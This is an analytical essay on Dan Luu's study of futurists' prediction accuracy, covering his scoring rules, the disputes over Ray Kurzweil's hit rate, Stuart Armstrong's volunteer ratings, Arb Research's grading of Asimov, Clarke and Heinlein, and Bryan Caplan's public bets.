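# Dan Luu's "Futurist prediction methods and accuracy" and the dispute over how to grade futurists

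## What Luu set out to test and how he scored predictions

"Futurist prediction methods and accuracy" is an essay by Dan Luu, a programmer and writer. It appeared on his website in September 2022 and runs to about 30,000 words, much of it a list of old predictions with a verdict on each. The predictions come from futurists known for broad forecasts about society and technology decades ahead. Luu could work out a hit rate (the share of scored predictions that he judged correct) for only three of them, and the highest was 10%.

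Luu's reading led him to ask how far to trust predictions about what humanity will face in 10 to 50 years, which some people now use to choose their work. Hardly any of today's forecasters have been making predictions at that range long enough to have a track record, so he studied older forecasters, whose predicted dates have passed, to see which methods had worked. Present-day forecasters who use methods with a bad history would then deserve less trust.

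He left most of that second step to a later post but began it in an appendix, where he criticizes longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future and so rely on long-range forecasts. He also disputes two more favorable assessments of past futurists, one by the research group Arb Research and one by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch (2022) highlighted the criticism of longtermists as the part relevant to the forum's readers.

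### The sample and the rules

To avoid singling out futurists with bad records, Luu started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and dropped six names, leaving eight. He could not easily find usable predictions by Laurie Anderson or Thorkil Kristensen. Stephen Hawking's predictions were mostly too far in the future to grade and read more like advice. Luu considered John Zerzan an advocate of political change rather than a forecaster of it, and he left out Arthur Harkins and David Sears as too obscure. None of the six appears to have been dropped for having a good record.

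Luu's main rule was to grade predictions as written. A prediction counts as correct only if its whole text came true by its date, so one that came partly true or came true late counts as wrong. For instance, the physicist Michio Kaku wrote in 1997 that by 2020 microprocessors as cheap as scrap paper would give us smart homes, cars, televisions, clothes, jewellery and money. Luu thinks this was a fairly good guess at the general direction, but he marks it wrong because the "and" requires every item on the list to come true and because Kaku implied that such objects would be everywhere.

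Luu did not count statements that something "may" happen, since no outcome could prove them false. He also left out statements that were already true when the author made them, and some that he felt unqualified to judge. He was lenient about faulty reasoning, however. The business writer Patrick Dixon predicted in 1998 that software would always have bugs, arguing that new chips arrive about every 20 months and programmers must keep rewriting everything for them. Luu considers this explanation completely wrong but still counts the prediction as correct.

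Luu applied the rule less mechanically than its wording suggests. Dixon predicted that digital cameras would rival film by 2020. They did so long before then, and Luu scored the prediction as correct but complained about the timing. Dixon also predicted that thousands of amateurs would broadcast over the internet from garages and bedrooms to tiny audiences. Vastly more people did so, and Luu scored the prediction as wrong because it was an underestimate. The second prediction looks about as true as the first if the rule is taken literally.

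### The scores

| Futurist | What Luu graded | Hit rate | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | A Wikipedia list of his predictions | 7% | |
| Michio Kaku | *Visions* (1997), up to about the middle | 3% | 6% with full credit for one half-right prediction |
| Patrick Dixon | *Futurewise* (1998), introduction and first chapter | 10% (8 of 79) | Better than the others on the big picture |
| Jacque Fresco | *Looking Forward* (1969) | None given | Mostly too far off; no hits among those already due |
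| Buckminster Fuller | One interview | None given | Too few predictions; no hits |
| Gerard K. O'Neill | *2081* and *The Technology Edge* | None given | Mostly dated 2081; about 0% of those already due |
| John Naisbitt | *Megatrends* | None given | Too vague; the one concrete prediction Luu found was wrong |
| Alvin Toffler | *Future Shock* (1970), in part | None given | Mostly too vague |

The percentages are less reliable than they look. If full credit for one half-right prediction would double Kaku's score from 3% to 6%, then that half point is his entire score, out of about 17 predictions. It also means that Luu sometimes gave half marks, regardless of his rule about near misses. For Dixon, Luu's list has at least ten "yes" verdicts, not eight, which would make the score about 13%. Luu commented that two of these predictions were boring, so he may have left them out of the total.

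Luu's treatment of easy predictions is a weakness in his scoring. He calls Dixon's forecast that share trading would move to cheap online brokers extremely boring, but counts it as a hit. He leaves out the forecast that mainstream television would lose prime-time viewers because it is boring, and he skips other safe statements about things continuing to happen. Leaving out true statements lowers the hit rate. If he had counted ten more of them, Dixon's score would have risen from 8 of 79 to 18 of 89, or 20%. That is still a poor record for someone selling foresight, but it is twice the published rate, and the difference would come entirely from which statements Luu chose to score.

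### What Luu thinks went wrong

Luu most often faults futurists for what he calls a "cocktail party" understanding of their subjects. Fuller, the architect of geodesic domes, thought we would be able to send people by radio because atoms, like radio waves, have frequencies. Dixon's case is less absurd but more revealing, because he was sometimes right despite weak reasoning. He predicted that people who cared about their data would back it up online because a hard disk now held as much as a thousand floppy disks, but portable 100-megabyte disks were already common and tape backup was available. He also predicted that as calls got cheaper, recording who called whom would become the main cost, so phone companies would stop keeping track. Luu points out that the record of a call takes up almost no data compared with the call itself.

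The futurists had thin knowledge of many subjects and tended to connect them with one or two big ideas. Kurzweil used accelerating growth. Kaku expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020 and optical fibre to survive, in part because fibre relies on "quantum" effects and, as he saw it, the microprocessor does not. Fresco believed the scientific method and computers could solve any problem he thought of. He predicted that the twenty-first century would need no law against murder, because people would understand and remove whatever conditions us to kill. Luu borrows the term "panacea thinking" for this reliance on a few big ideas. He finds that the futurists also had a related habit of seeing only the upside of a technology, and that they started from assumptions with no evidence behind them. For example, Fresco believed he could derive the future from the values people would hold in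 it, but the values he used were his own.

Some futurists were also certain about their predictions, especially predictions that a growth curve would continue. Toffler, whose book argued that the pace of change would make people ill, based much of his case on curves of population, economic output and travel speed. Travel speed, for example, rose from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit. Luu says Toffler tended to pick trends that were about to stop.

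Finally, the futurists did not review their mistakes. They made vague predictions and claimed credit for whatever resembled them, or they made many predictions and remembered only the hits. At a hit rate of 4%, 500 predictions yield 20 successes, which is enough to build a reputation if nobody counts the 480 misses. Pessimists do this too. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by predicting mass famine in the 1970s, and when it didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

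This last charge doesn't fit O'Neill, a physicist who campaigned for space colonies, very well, because he spent more pages than any of the others on why earlier futurists had failed. He concluded that they had underrated technology, especially spaceflight. He corrected for this and predicted that by about 2010 there would be many colonies in space, with more under construction each year. Studying errors did not make his predictions accurate, at least when the errors were other people's and he responded by leaning the opposite way.

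### The people who did better

Faults common to people who failed prove little unless we know whether people who succeeded share them. Nobody on Wikipedia's list had succeeded, so Luu relied on memory for examples of people who had.

One is Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google and who in 2004 made ten predictions about computing, most of them for the next five to ten years. Luu discards one as not really a prediction and scores the rest 4.5 out of 9 as written, or between 7 and 8 if getting the direction right is enough. Yegge predicted that whoever brought socialising, publishing and entertainment together in one place would get very rich, and Facebook launched the same year. In an earlier post on the same list, Luu found that every prediction was directionally right except one about the programming language Lisp. He blamed most of the misses on inertia, as new technology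 took longer to replace old than Yegge had expected. Yegge responded that people had been a little too generous to him.

Luu also counts Microsoft's leadership in the 1990s as a success, based on internal memos that became public in the legal case against the company. They include Nathan Myhrvold's "Road Kill on the Information Highway" from 1993 and Bill Gates's "The Internet Tidal Wave" from 1995. The executives saw that the web browser could become a platform like Windows, and one more important than any operating system. They also saw how Microsoft might lose control of it. Luu doesn't score the memos because they contain no dated predictions, but he rates their picture of the future on par with Yegge's predictions, which scored 7 or 8 out of 9. He finds the memos more impressive because the executives attempted more.

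The last is Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who makes public bets on exact terms and who, by his own count, had won 23 out of 23. Luu attributes this record to Caplan taking the safe side of bets that the other party should never have offered. He quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who makes a similar point but allows for luck, since Caplan bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left one month after the deadline. Caplan (2016), in *Why I Win*, had already denied that he simply sides with the consensus, which on interesting questions he tends to find "innumerate and paranoid". An Econlib post, written when Caplan had 20 wins and no losses, estimates that his habit of taking the more rational side would have won him about 16, which leaves about four to be explained by skill or luck.

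Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, writes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the streak had reached 24 when he challenged Caplan. It was still intact in March 2024, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about Caplan's bets. Two of the bets he had open by then have gone badly for him.

In January 2023, after ChatGPT scored a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan bet Barnett $500 that no AI would get an A on five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, he argued from base rates that new technologies fall short of their promise at least 95% of the time. Three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, comfortably an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year and a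 B in three years. He did not concede, but gave himself only a 10 to 15% chance of winning, by luck. To rule out that GPT-4 had seen the questions before, he then tested it on an exam for a new course. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

The other concerns global temperature. Caplan (2014) offered to bet that the apparent pause in warming would last another 15 years, and the economist Yoram Bauman accepted at three to one. Bauman wins if the average for 2015–2029 exceeds the average for 2000–2014 by more than 0.05°C, which means it must be more than 0.68°C above the twentieth-century average. Bauman (2026), in *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet with Bryan Caplan*, gives the average for the first eleven years as 1.01°C. For Caplan to win, the remaining four would have to average about a quarter of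 a degree below the twentieth-century level. Luu had already expected Caplan to lose this bet.

Two losses against 24 wins would leave Caplan above 90%, but the exam bet is still a problem for anyone who wants to learn from his method. A reader commenting under the original bet had warned that relying on base rates will make you right 95% of the time but blind to every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. Luu similarly says that Caplan's approach cannot forecast a big change until the change is already very likely. The approach is therefore of little use to the readers Luu began with, who want to know which big changes are coming.

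Caplan has continued to bet in this direction. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he describes a bet that pays Karnofsky $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, and pays Caplan $1,000 otherwise. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he explains that he has also bet Eliezer Yudkowsky and Greg Colburn that the world will survive until 2030. Winning those bets would lengthen his winning streak, but a loss would go unrecorded because no one would be alive to record it.

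### Is it a fair comparison?

Luu concedes that choosing the accurate group from memory brings in "quite a few potential biases". To see how much this could matter, suppose Yegge's true hit rate were 10%, like Dixon's. He would still get four or more of nine independent predictions right a little under 1% of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation if he had been picked at random. But if a hundred or so programmers had posted lists like his in 2004, luck alone would produce about one such score, and people would remember that list. Luu's answer is that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him, often for the reasons Yegge had given. This is the right kind of answer, but it rests on Luu's informal sampling of old posts, and partly on internal Google posts that outsiders cannot read.

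The groups' records were also measured in different ways. Yegge's 50% is a strict score on nine predictions about his own industry. Caplan's 100% is his own tally of bets that he chose to accept, one of them at odds of a hundred to one. The Microsoft memos have no score, and Luu's praise for them is hard to reconcile with his refusal to compare Naisbitt with the others because vague predictions are so much easier to make sound right. The memos were undated too. Luu distinguishes them by their detail, since the executives described mechanisms that turned out to be the real ones. Valuing that detail seems reasonable, but Luu judged it with hindsight and did not state it as a rule that he could apply to everyone.

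Luu's case is stronger on time horizons. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead and the futurists often looked much further, which ought to favour Yegge, but the futurists also made plenty of short-range predictions and were far less accurate than Yegge on those. In 1998, Dixon predicted that mobile phones would be free by 2000, that phone systems would have practically perfect voice recognition by 2005, and that typing would be obsolete by 2008.

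Steve Ballmer's prediction about the iPhone is a problem for the claim about expertise. As head of Microsoft, he said the phone had no chance of a significant market share, though Luu thinks Ballmer and his colleagues had information as good as their predecessors had a decade earlier. If Luu had remembered the Microsoft of 2007 instead of the Microsoft of 1995, the company would have counted as evidence against the claim. Luu offers a second case, a competitor of Google's that had the same information about deep learning but misjudged it for years. A third case is in his earlier post on Yegge, where Luu calls his own record at picking successful chip startups "decidedly mixed". Of three that he thought good bets, one was a solid success, one failed and one perhaps broke even.

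Luu concludes that shallow knowledge goes with bad forecasts and deep knowledge with good ones, but his evidence for the first claim is stronger. He shows it at length, across eight people he did not choose. He illustrates the second claim with a few people he picked himself, and Caplan, who has the best record of all, is not an example of it. Luu partly admits this when he writes that good high-level techniques guarantee nothing and that "you really need to think about things".

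Luu says he read *Superforecasting*, psychologist Philip Tetlock's book on what distinguishes accurate forecasters in large studies, only after writing 98% of his essay, and found that it agreed with him. According to his notes on the book, people who base every forecast on one big idea do badly. Good forecasters need not be exceptionally clever, but they are fluent with numbers, think in probabilities, change methods to suit the question and write their forecasts down precisely.

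Tetlock and Luu agree less closely on expertise. Tetlock's good forecasters mostly worked outside their own fields and researched each question, whereas Yegge and the Microsoft executives had spent years in theirs. Both groups studied the facts in detail, but an outsider willing to do that work can follow Tetlock's version of the advice and mostly can't follow Luu's.

Luu's and Tetlock's findings differ on how far ahead people can predict. Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out, and he sees no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Some of Luu's accurate group seem to have predicted further ahead than that. Luu suggests that they had easier questions. Whether computers will keep getting smaller is a question about a trend, while the Arab Spring, one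 of Tetlock's examples, depended on a run of coincidences that nobody could have foreseen. This explanation has some merit, but the futurists were mostly forecasting trends too, and they got them wrong.

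## Ray Kurzweil: 86 percent, 7 percent or something between

Of the eight futurists on Luu's list, Ray Kurzweil relies on trends most openly and is the only one whose predictions other people had already graded in detail. An inventor, he built the first scanner that could read any typeface and then a reading machine for the blind. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains sets of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil gave himself 94% and later 86% for the 2009 set. Two groups of volunteers gave him 42% and 30% for the same year, and Luu gave him 7% on a different list of predictions.

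The dispute began in 2009, before the year was over, when the blog post *Disappointment in the Future* went through a list of Kurzweil's predictions for that year and found that it was "not looking good". In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov named seven that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108. By his count, which John Rennie quotes in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), 89 of the 108 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, which makes 102 in total.

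That October, Kurzweil (2010) published a full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, in which he counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% figure combines the first two groups, 127 of 147.

Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, later presented the 86% as Kurzweil's record on everything he had predicted since the 1990s, and cited a Wikipedia list as evidence. Luu graded the list as it stood when Diamandis cited it. Its predictions run from a voice-activated typewriter due in 1985 to developments due in 2019. Luu judged 4 of 59 correct, or 7 of 62 if three doubtful ones are counted as correct. His result shows that Diamandis's evidence doesn't support the claim, but it isn't a recount of Kurzweil's 147 predictions. Much of the list concerns 2019, which Kurzweil's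 tallies don't cover.

The volunteers worked for Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013), they graded the predictions for 2009, which he had split into 172 statements. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% correct or essentially correct |
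| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | The same statements | 30% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% of ratings true or weakly true |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia list, 1985 to 2019 | 7% correct, or 11% on the looser count |

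### What counts as a computer

Kurzweil and his critics mostly agree about which gadgets existed in 2009 but disagree about what his predictions meant. For example, he predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Kurzweil marks this essentially correct. He imagines someone at a desk with a phone, camera, music player and headset, adds the desktop machine and printer, and then says that new processors each contain two, four or eight "computers", meaning cores. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results objected that a processor with several cores is still one computer.

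Another prediction was that computers with sharp displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards to thin books. Kurzweil again rates his prediction "essentially correct", citing the iPod nano and a computer worn on the wrist. Luu marks a similar prediction from the Wikipedia list wrong because the word "and" means that all the sizes were required, and only the book-sized computers had arrived.

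Kurzweil also stands by his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use in 2009, because makers of image sensors were already stacking circuits vertically. Rennie calls them a niche product. Kurzweil's defence includes a forecast that chips built with the main stacking technique would reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015, which is hard to reconcile with their being common six years earlier.

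Kurzweil is much stricter about wording when strictness helps him. He had predicted displays in eyeglasses that project images into the eye, and when critics said that hardly anyone had them, he answered that he never said they would be common. Luu replies that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a few specialist users are enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it. IEEE Spectrum makes the same complaint about his defences as a whole, saying that he accuses his critics of "myopic" reading while his own case often depends on the exact wording.

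The graders also had to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted these as two statements, and one of his raters reported marking the first false and the second true. This gives Kurzweil one out of two, even though the only interesting part of the forecast was wrong. Under Luu's rule about "and", the whole forecast would be a single wrong prediction.

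### Armstrong's volunteers

Armstrong first chose ten of the 2009 predictions at random and graded them himself. He found five true to some extent and four false, and could not classify one. He then asked for volunteers, and nine of the eighteen who signed up submitted assessments. Each received the 172 statements in a different random order and worked down the list, marking each statement true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

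He let raters count anything that had come true by 2011 and told them not to mark a statement down for being obvious. But he also told them not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous predictions. The test was whether somebody who believed a prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

The nine graders produced 531 ratings, about three for each statement. Of these, 42% were true or weakly true (27% were plainly true) and 46% were false or weakly false. Volunteers on Youtopia, a site that awarded points for good deeds, graded the same statements and rated 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Theirs is the weaker study because they could choose which statements to grade and could see one another's answers. Still, the two groups had nearly the same instructions, so the 12-point gap in true ratings gives some idea of how much the results depend on who does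 the grading.

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. He argued that even 30% was far better than chance. When a reader asked what the chance rate was, he replied that his claim was a subjective impression, because the predictions were too varied to work out a base rate. Every verdict on Kurzweil has the same problem, since 30% could be excellent or dismal, depending on how widely the predictions were already believed.

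Luu considers the 2009 data too thin to use, and three ratings per statement is not much. But he makes two mistakes about how Armstrong collected the ratings. Armstrong thanks a volunteer, Olivia Schaefer, for rating every prediction and does not list himself among the nine raters, but Luu writes that Armstrong rated them all. Luu also blames the noise on raters picking statements arbitrarily, but the nine followed their random lists almost perfectly, with three slips in 531 ratings. Schaefer supplied about a third of the ratings, but giving each rater equal weight changes the percentages by only about one point.

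The 2019 study was much larger. According to *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, each rater would receive all 105 statements in random order and use the same five-point scale. Thirty-four people returned 3,078 ratings, and 24 completed the whole list. About half the ratings were "false", 15% "weakly false", 10% "cannot decide", 12% "weakly true" and 12% "true". Predictions about virtual reality did worst. The raters agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of them rated false and about projected images or simulated touch. The statement rated truest on average was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

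### What 12% of the ratings means

Luu's main objection concerns the 12%. It is a share of ratings, and he argues that people read it as a share of predictions.

For example, suppose ten people each rate ten predictions, and 10 of their 100 ratings (10%) are "true". If all ten "true" ratings went to one prediction, the group judged one prediction in ten true. If every prediction got one "true" and nine "false", the group judged none true.

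The problem gets worse if people skip questions. Suppose everyone agrees that one prediction is true and another is false, but all ten people rate the true one and only two rate the false one. Then 10 of the 12 ratings, or 83%, are "true", although only one of the two predictions is.

Luu instead averages the ratings for each prediction, with 1 for true and 5 for false, and rounds the result to the nearest grade. Only 3 of the 105 predictions (about 3%) then count as true. He concludes that pooling the ratings inflated Kurzweil's score fourfold.

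RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, where Armstrong had published both studies, replied to Luu in a post that LessWrong's *Futurism*, the site's index on the subject, dates to 14 September 2022. He recounted the 105 predictions in several ways:

| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Average rating below 2 | 8 | 8% |
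| Middle rating (median) is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| Most common rating is "true" | 14 | 13% |

Luu's 3% is therefore the lowest of four reasonable answers. RobertM objects that averaging the ratings lets a few dissenters outweigh everybody else. If eight people out of ten rate a prediction as true (1) and two as false (5), the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". But using the most common rating can hide disagreement. For the prediction that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used, "true" was the most common rating, yet the average was about 2.5 because many raters chose 4 or 5. They probably disagreed about what "widely" meant, which no method of combining the ratings can resolve.

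Averaging also moves predictions away from the bottom of the scale. By Luu's count, 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) round to "false", compared with about half of the individual ratings. Another 70 fall between "true" and "false". If this method puts the share of true predictions at 3%, it also puts the share of false ones at 30%, but Luu uses only the first figure in his argument against Kurzweil.

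Luu's objection about skipped questions matters less than he thinks, although he is right that a share of ratings is not a share of predictions. He wrote that raters had skipped arbitrary questions, but only four of the 34 left gaps. The others who didn't finish stopped partway down a list in random order, which shouldn't favour any kind of prediction. Removing the four didn't change the percentages at two significant figures, and RobertM got the same counts after removing nine raters with substantial gaps. Luu had allowed that the pooled figure could mean something if there were a system for who rated what, and a random order serves reasonably well as one.

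Luu also distrusts the raters, because LessWrong's readers sometimes vote for comments that he considers obviously wrong. His example was a comment with five votes about why cars don't have six doors. RobertM pointed out that the graders were not a random sample of the people who write popular comments. Nearly half had given their names, so a sceptic could look up what they had written. RobertM wouldn't rely on the averages either. Of the 14 predictions whose most common rating was best, he thought 8 were true and perhaps 5 or 6 of those were nontrivial.

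Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by resolving each doubtful number in the direction he favours. Luu writes that Karnofsky took 12% of the predictions to be true, but Karnofsky's post doesn't contain that figure. It reports that 52% of the 2019 predictions were flatly false, and that false and weakly false predictions outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu is right that Karnofsky treats ratings as if they were predictions, but this makes Kurzweil look worse in the figure Karnofsky quotes, since Luu's averaging would give 30% false instead of 52%.

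Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive but with some notable hits. "Mediocre" is defensible for the 2009 predictions, whose ratings were split nearly evenly between true and false. Even the generous count puts only about a quarter of the 2019 ratings on the true side, so "fine" is hard to defend for that year. The choice between the two labels depends less on the counts than on how much credit Kurzweil deserves for things that happened late.

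### Late or wrong

Kurzweil thinks he deserves a lot of credit for predictions that come true a few years late. He has a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, by conversing like a human, before the end of 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer fails the test in 2029, so Kapor wins the money, but it passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct, given that his critics expect such things to take centuries or never happen.

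Several of Kurzweil's predictions that had not come true by their dates have since done so, at least in part. He expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong, and in 2022 he still found the translations "comically bad", though good enough to help a tourist. Phones and earbuds can now translate a spoken conversation between major languages. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 computers would create their own work in every field of the arts, which Luu also marked wrong. Programs that produce pictures, songs and video on request have since become ordinary consumer products.

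Kurzweil expected driverless cars before 2010, communicating with sensors embedded along the roads, and a ban on unassisted highway driving by 2019. Driverless taxis arrived later than he predicted and now carry paying passengers in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco. But the transport system he described has not arrived. The taxis carry their own sensors, they began on city streets, and people may still drive themselves on the highway.

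Other predictions still look wrong. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon in computers, paper books are not close to obsolete, and most people who cannot walk do not have robotic legs. The Wikipedia page also listed a prediction of flying cars based on nanotechnology by 2026, and that year is almost over. A reader who returned to Armstrong's results in 2020 had already noticed that Kurzweil was much better on software than on hardware or biology. Anyone using his forecasts would do better to treat software separately, because allowing the same extra time for every prediction would make many of the software predictions correct but few of the others.

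Readers of the 2019 study suggested two such allowances. Kurzweil might always be about ten years early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Either way, the predictions he made in 1999 for 2009 would come true around 2019. His predictions for 2019 would come true around 2029 under the first idea and 2039 under the second. Armstrong noted that both ideas are hard to test because most of the predictions stay true once they become true, so the score should rise with time anyway. Predictions can also come true for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil's theory. He had said that most teaching and most meetings would be remote in 2019, which was wrong, but a pandemic made them remote a few months later.

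Whether a decade's delay matters depends on what the forecast is for. A forecaster who is reliably ten years early could still be useful to people who choose their work based on the problems they expect humanity to face decades from now. But Kurzweil says he took up forecasting to time his own projects, because inventions fail when their timing is wrong. By that standard, a prediction that comes true ten years late is wrong. Rennie observes that anyone who had launched a product around 1999 that depended on automatic drivers or live translation could have been in trouble.

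Luu rejects boldness as an excuse for Kurzweil's record because the predictions Kurzweil got right were not the bold ones. They included continued growth of the world economy without a global collapse, and the wide use of cochlear implants, which continued a slow and steady rise. If one person makes 40 boring predictions and gets 7 right, and another makes the same 40 plus 22 wild ones that all fail, Luu sees no reason to give the second person extra credit. He invented these numbers for illustration and did not sort all of Kurzweil's predictions into boring and wild.

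Rennie makes a similar point about Kurzweil's most celebrated success, his 1990 forecast that ordinary people would use portable computers to reach worldwide information networks. France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and talk to strangers.

Luu's score doesn't count some of Kurzweil's bolder hits, though. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Luu acknowledges that the Wikipedia list omits this prediction, along with some of Kurzweil's failures. Kurzweil also predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were in wide use by then, and the reader who revisited Armstrong's results in 2020 thought people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea.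 Luu marks the prediction wrong because of the genetic algorithms, so it is not among the hits he calls boring.

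## Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kahn: were they fine?

The main evidence in Karnofsky's post is the record of predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, made outside their fiction. Kurzweil appears only in an appendix. Karnofsky had argued that this century could be the most important in history because of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a common objection by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, if we don't just pick those who became famous for being right. If they were hopeless at it, a reader could dismiss forecasts of transformative AI without finding a specific flaw in them.

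Karnofsky had found few systematic answers, so in 2022 he commissioned one from Arb Research. He wanted it to cover people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, had thought about them reasonably hard and were not famous for their accuracy. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase and took the names that came up.

Some readers of Karnofsky's post on LessWrong doubted that this removed the bias. One argued that writers whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous might never have joined the Big Three. Another pointed out that Asimov was a well-known futurologist as well as a novelist.

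Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb spent about eight weeks on the work. They collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and found the predictions by searching for patterns in the text and by reading. Contractors helped score the predictions as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Arb published the data and offered $5 for each cell it changed in response to a criticism.

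Overall, Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either", while Karnofsky concludes that they did "fine".

### The near misses

Karnofsky used only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He calculated the hit rates without the ambiguous cases and near misses:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the third group | Hit rate with the third group as wrong |
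|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu objects to leaving out the near misses. He would drop only the ambiguous predictions, which puts his figures between the last two columns. Arb combined near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category, so finding the exact figures would mean going through all 69 cases again. Even if all 69 were near misses, including them would lower Asimov's score by nine points, Clarke's by seven and Heinlein's by three.

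Luu's rule also works less well here than it did for Kurzweil, who usually gave dates. Most of the predictions Arb examined had no deadline, so they can't be marked late. Scientific American, reviewing Asimov's 1964 forecasts, concluded that almost every technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine, which is a good reason to be strict when the writer named a year.

Karnofsky does round up in one place that Luu doesn't mention. His summary puts Asimov at "about half" right and Heinlein at "closer to 35%", but his tables give 44% and 32%.

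Karnofsky gives more weight to the difficult predictions, those rated 4 or 5. He also picks out a smaller set that were difficult, purely about technology and clearly dated. The lower hit rate in each range counts the third group as wrong:

| Writer | Difficult: correct, incorrect, third group | Hit rate | Difficult, technical and dated | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10, 11, 7 | 36–48% | 5, 1, 4 | 50–83% |
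| Clarke | 14, 10, 4 | 50–58% | 6, 5, 2 | 46–55% |
| Heinlein | 1, 16, 1 | 6% | 0, 1, 1 | 0% |

The smaller set contains only 25 of the 458 predictions, and Asimov's 83% is five correct predictions out of six. One of the five is his 1964 forecast that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. Karnofsky thinks this forecast would have been impressive even in 2004.

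The difficulty ratings look unreliable. Asimov and Clarke did better on difficult predictions than on easier ones, the opposite of what one would expect. By Karnofsky's method, all three writers have hit rates between 42% and 45% on the easier predictions, although a rating of 1 or 2 is supposed to mean that the public or the experts already agreed with the prediction.

Some ratings in Arb's Clarke file help explain this. "Antideath hormone therapy", which a character in one of his books begins in 2002, has a difficulty of 1, and flying cars have a 2. If the scorers often gave low ratings to wild predictions that failed, they kept those failures out of the difficult group and made that group's hit rate look better. Karnofsky's contrast between an impressive Asimov and an unserious Heinlein depends heavily on the difficulty ratings.

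### What Arb accepted as a prediction

Luu also complains that many of Arb's hits aren't predictions he would score. One item marked "unambiguously right" is a string of questions, including whether the public would lose interest in sport if computers made results more predictable or whether there would always be enough unpredictability. Another hit is that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". A third is that the consequences of waste and pollution will become more apparent and efforts to deal with them more strenuous. Luu sees this as a trend already in progress that the writer expected to grow somewhat.

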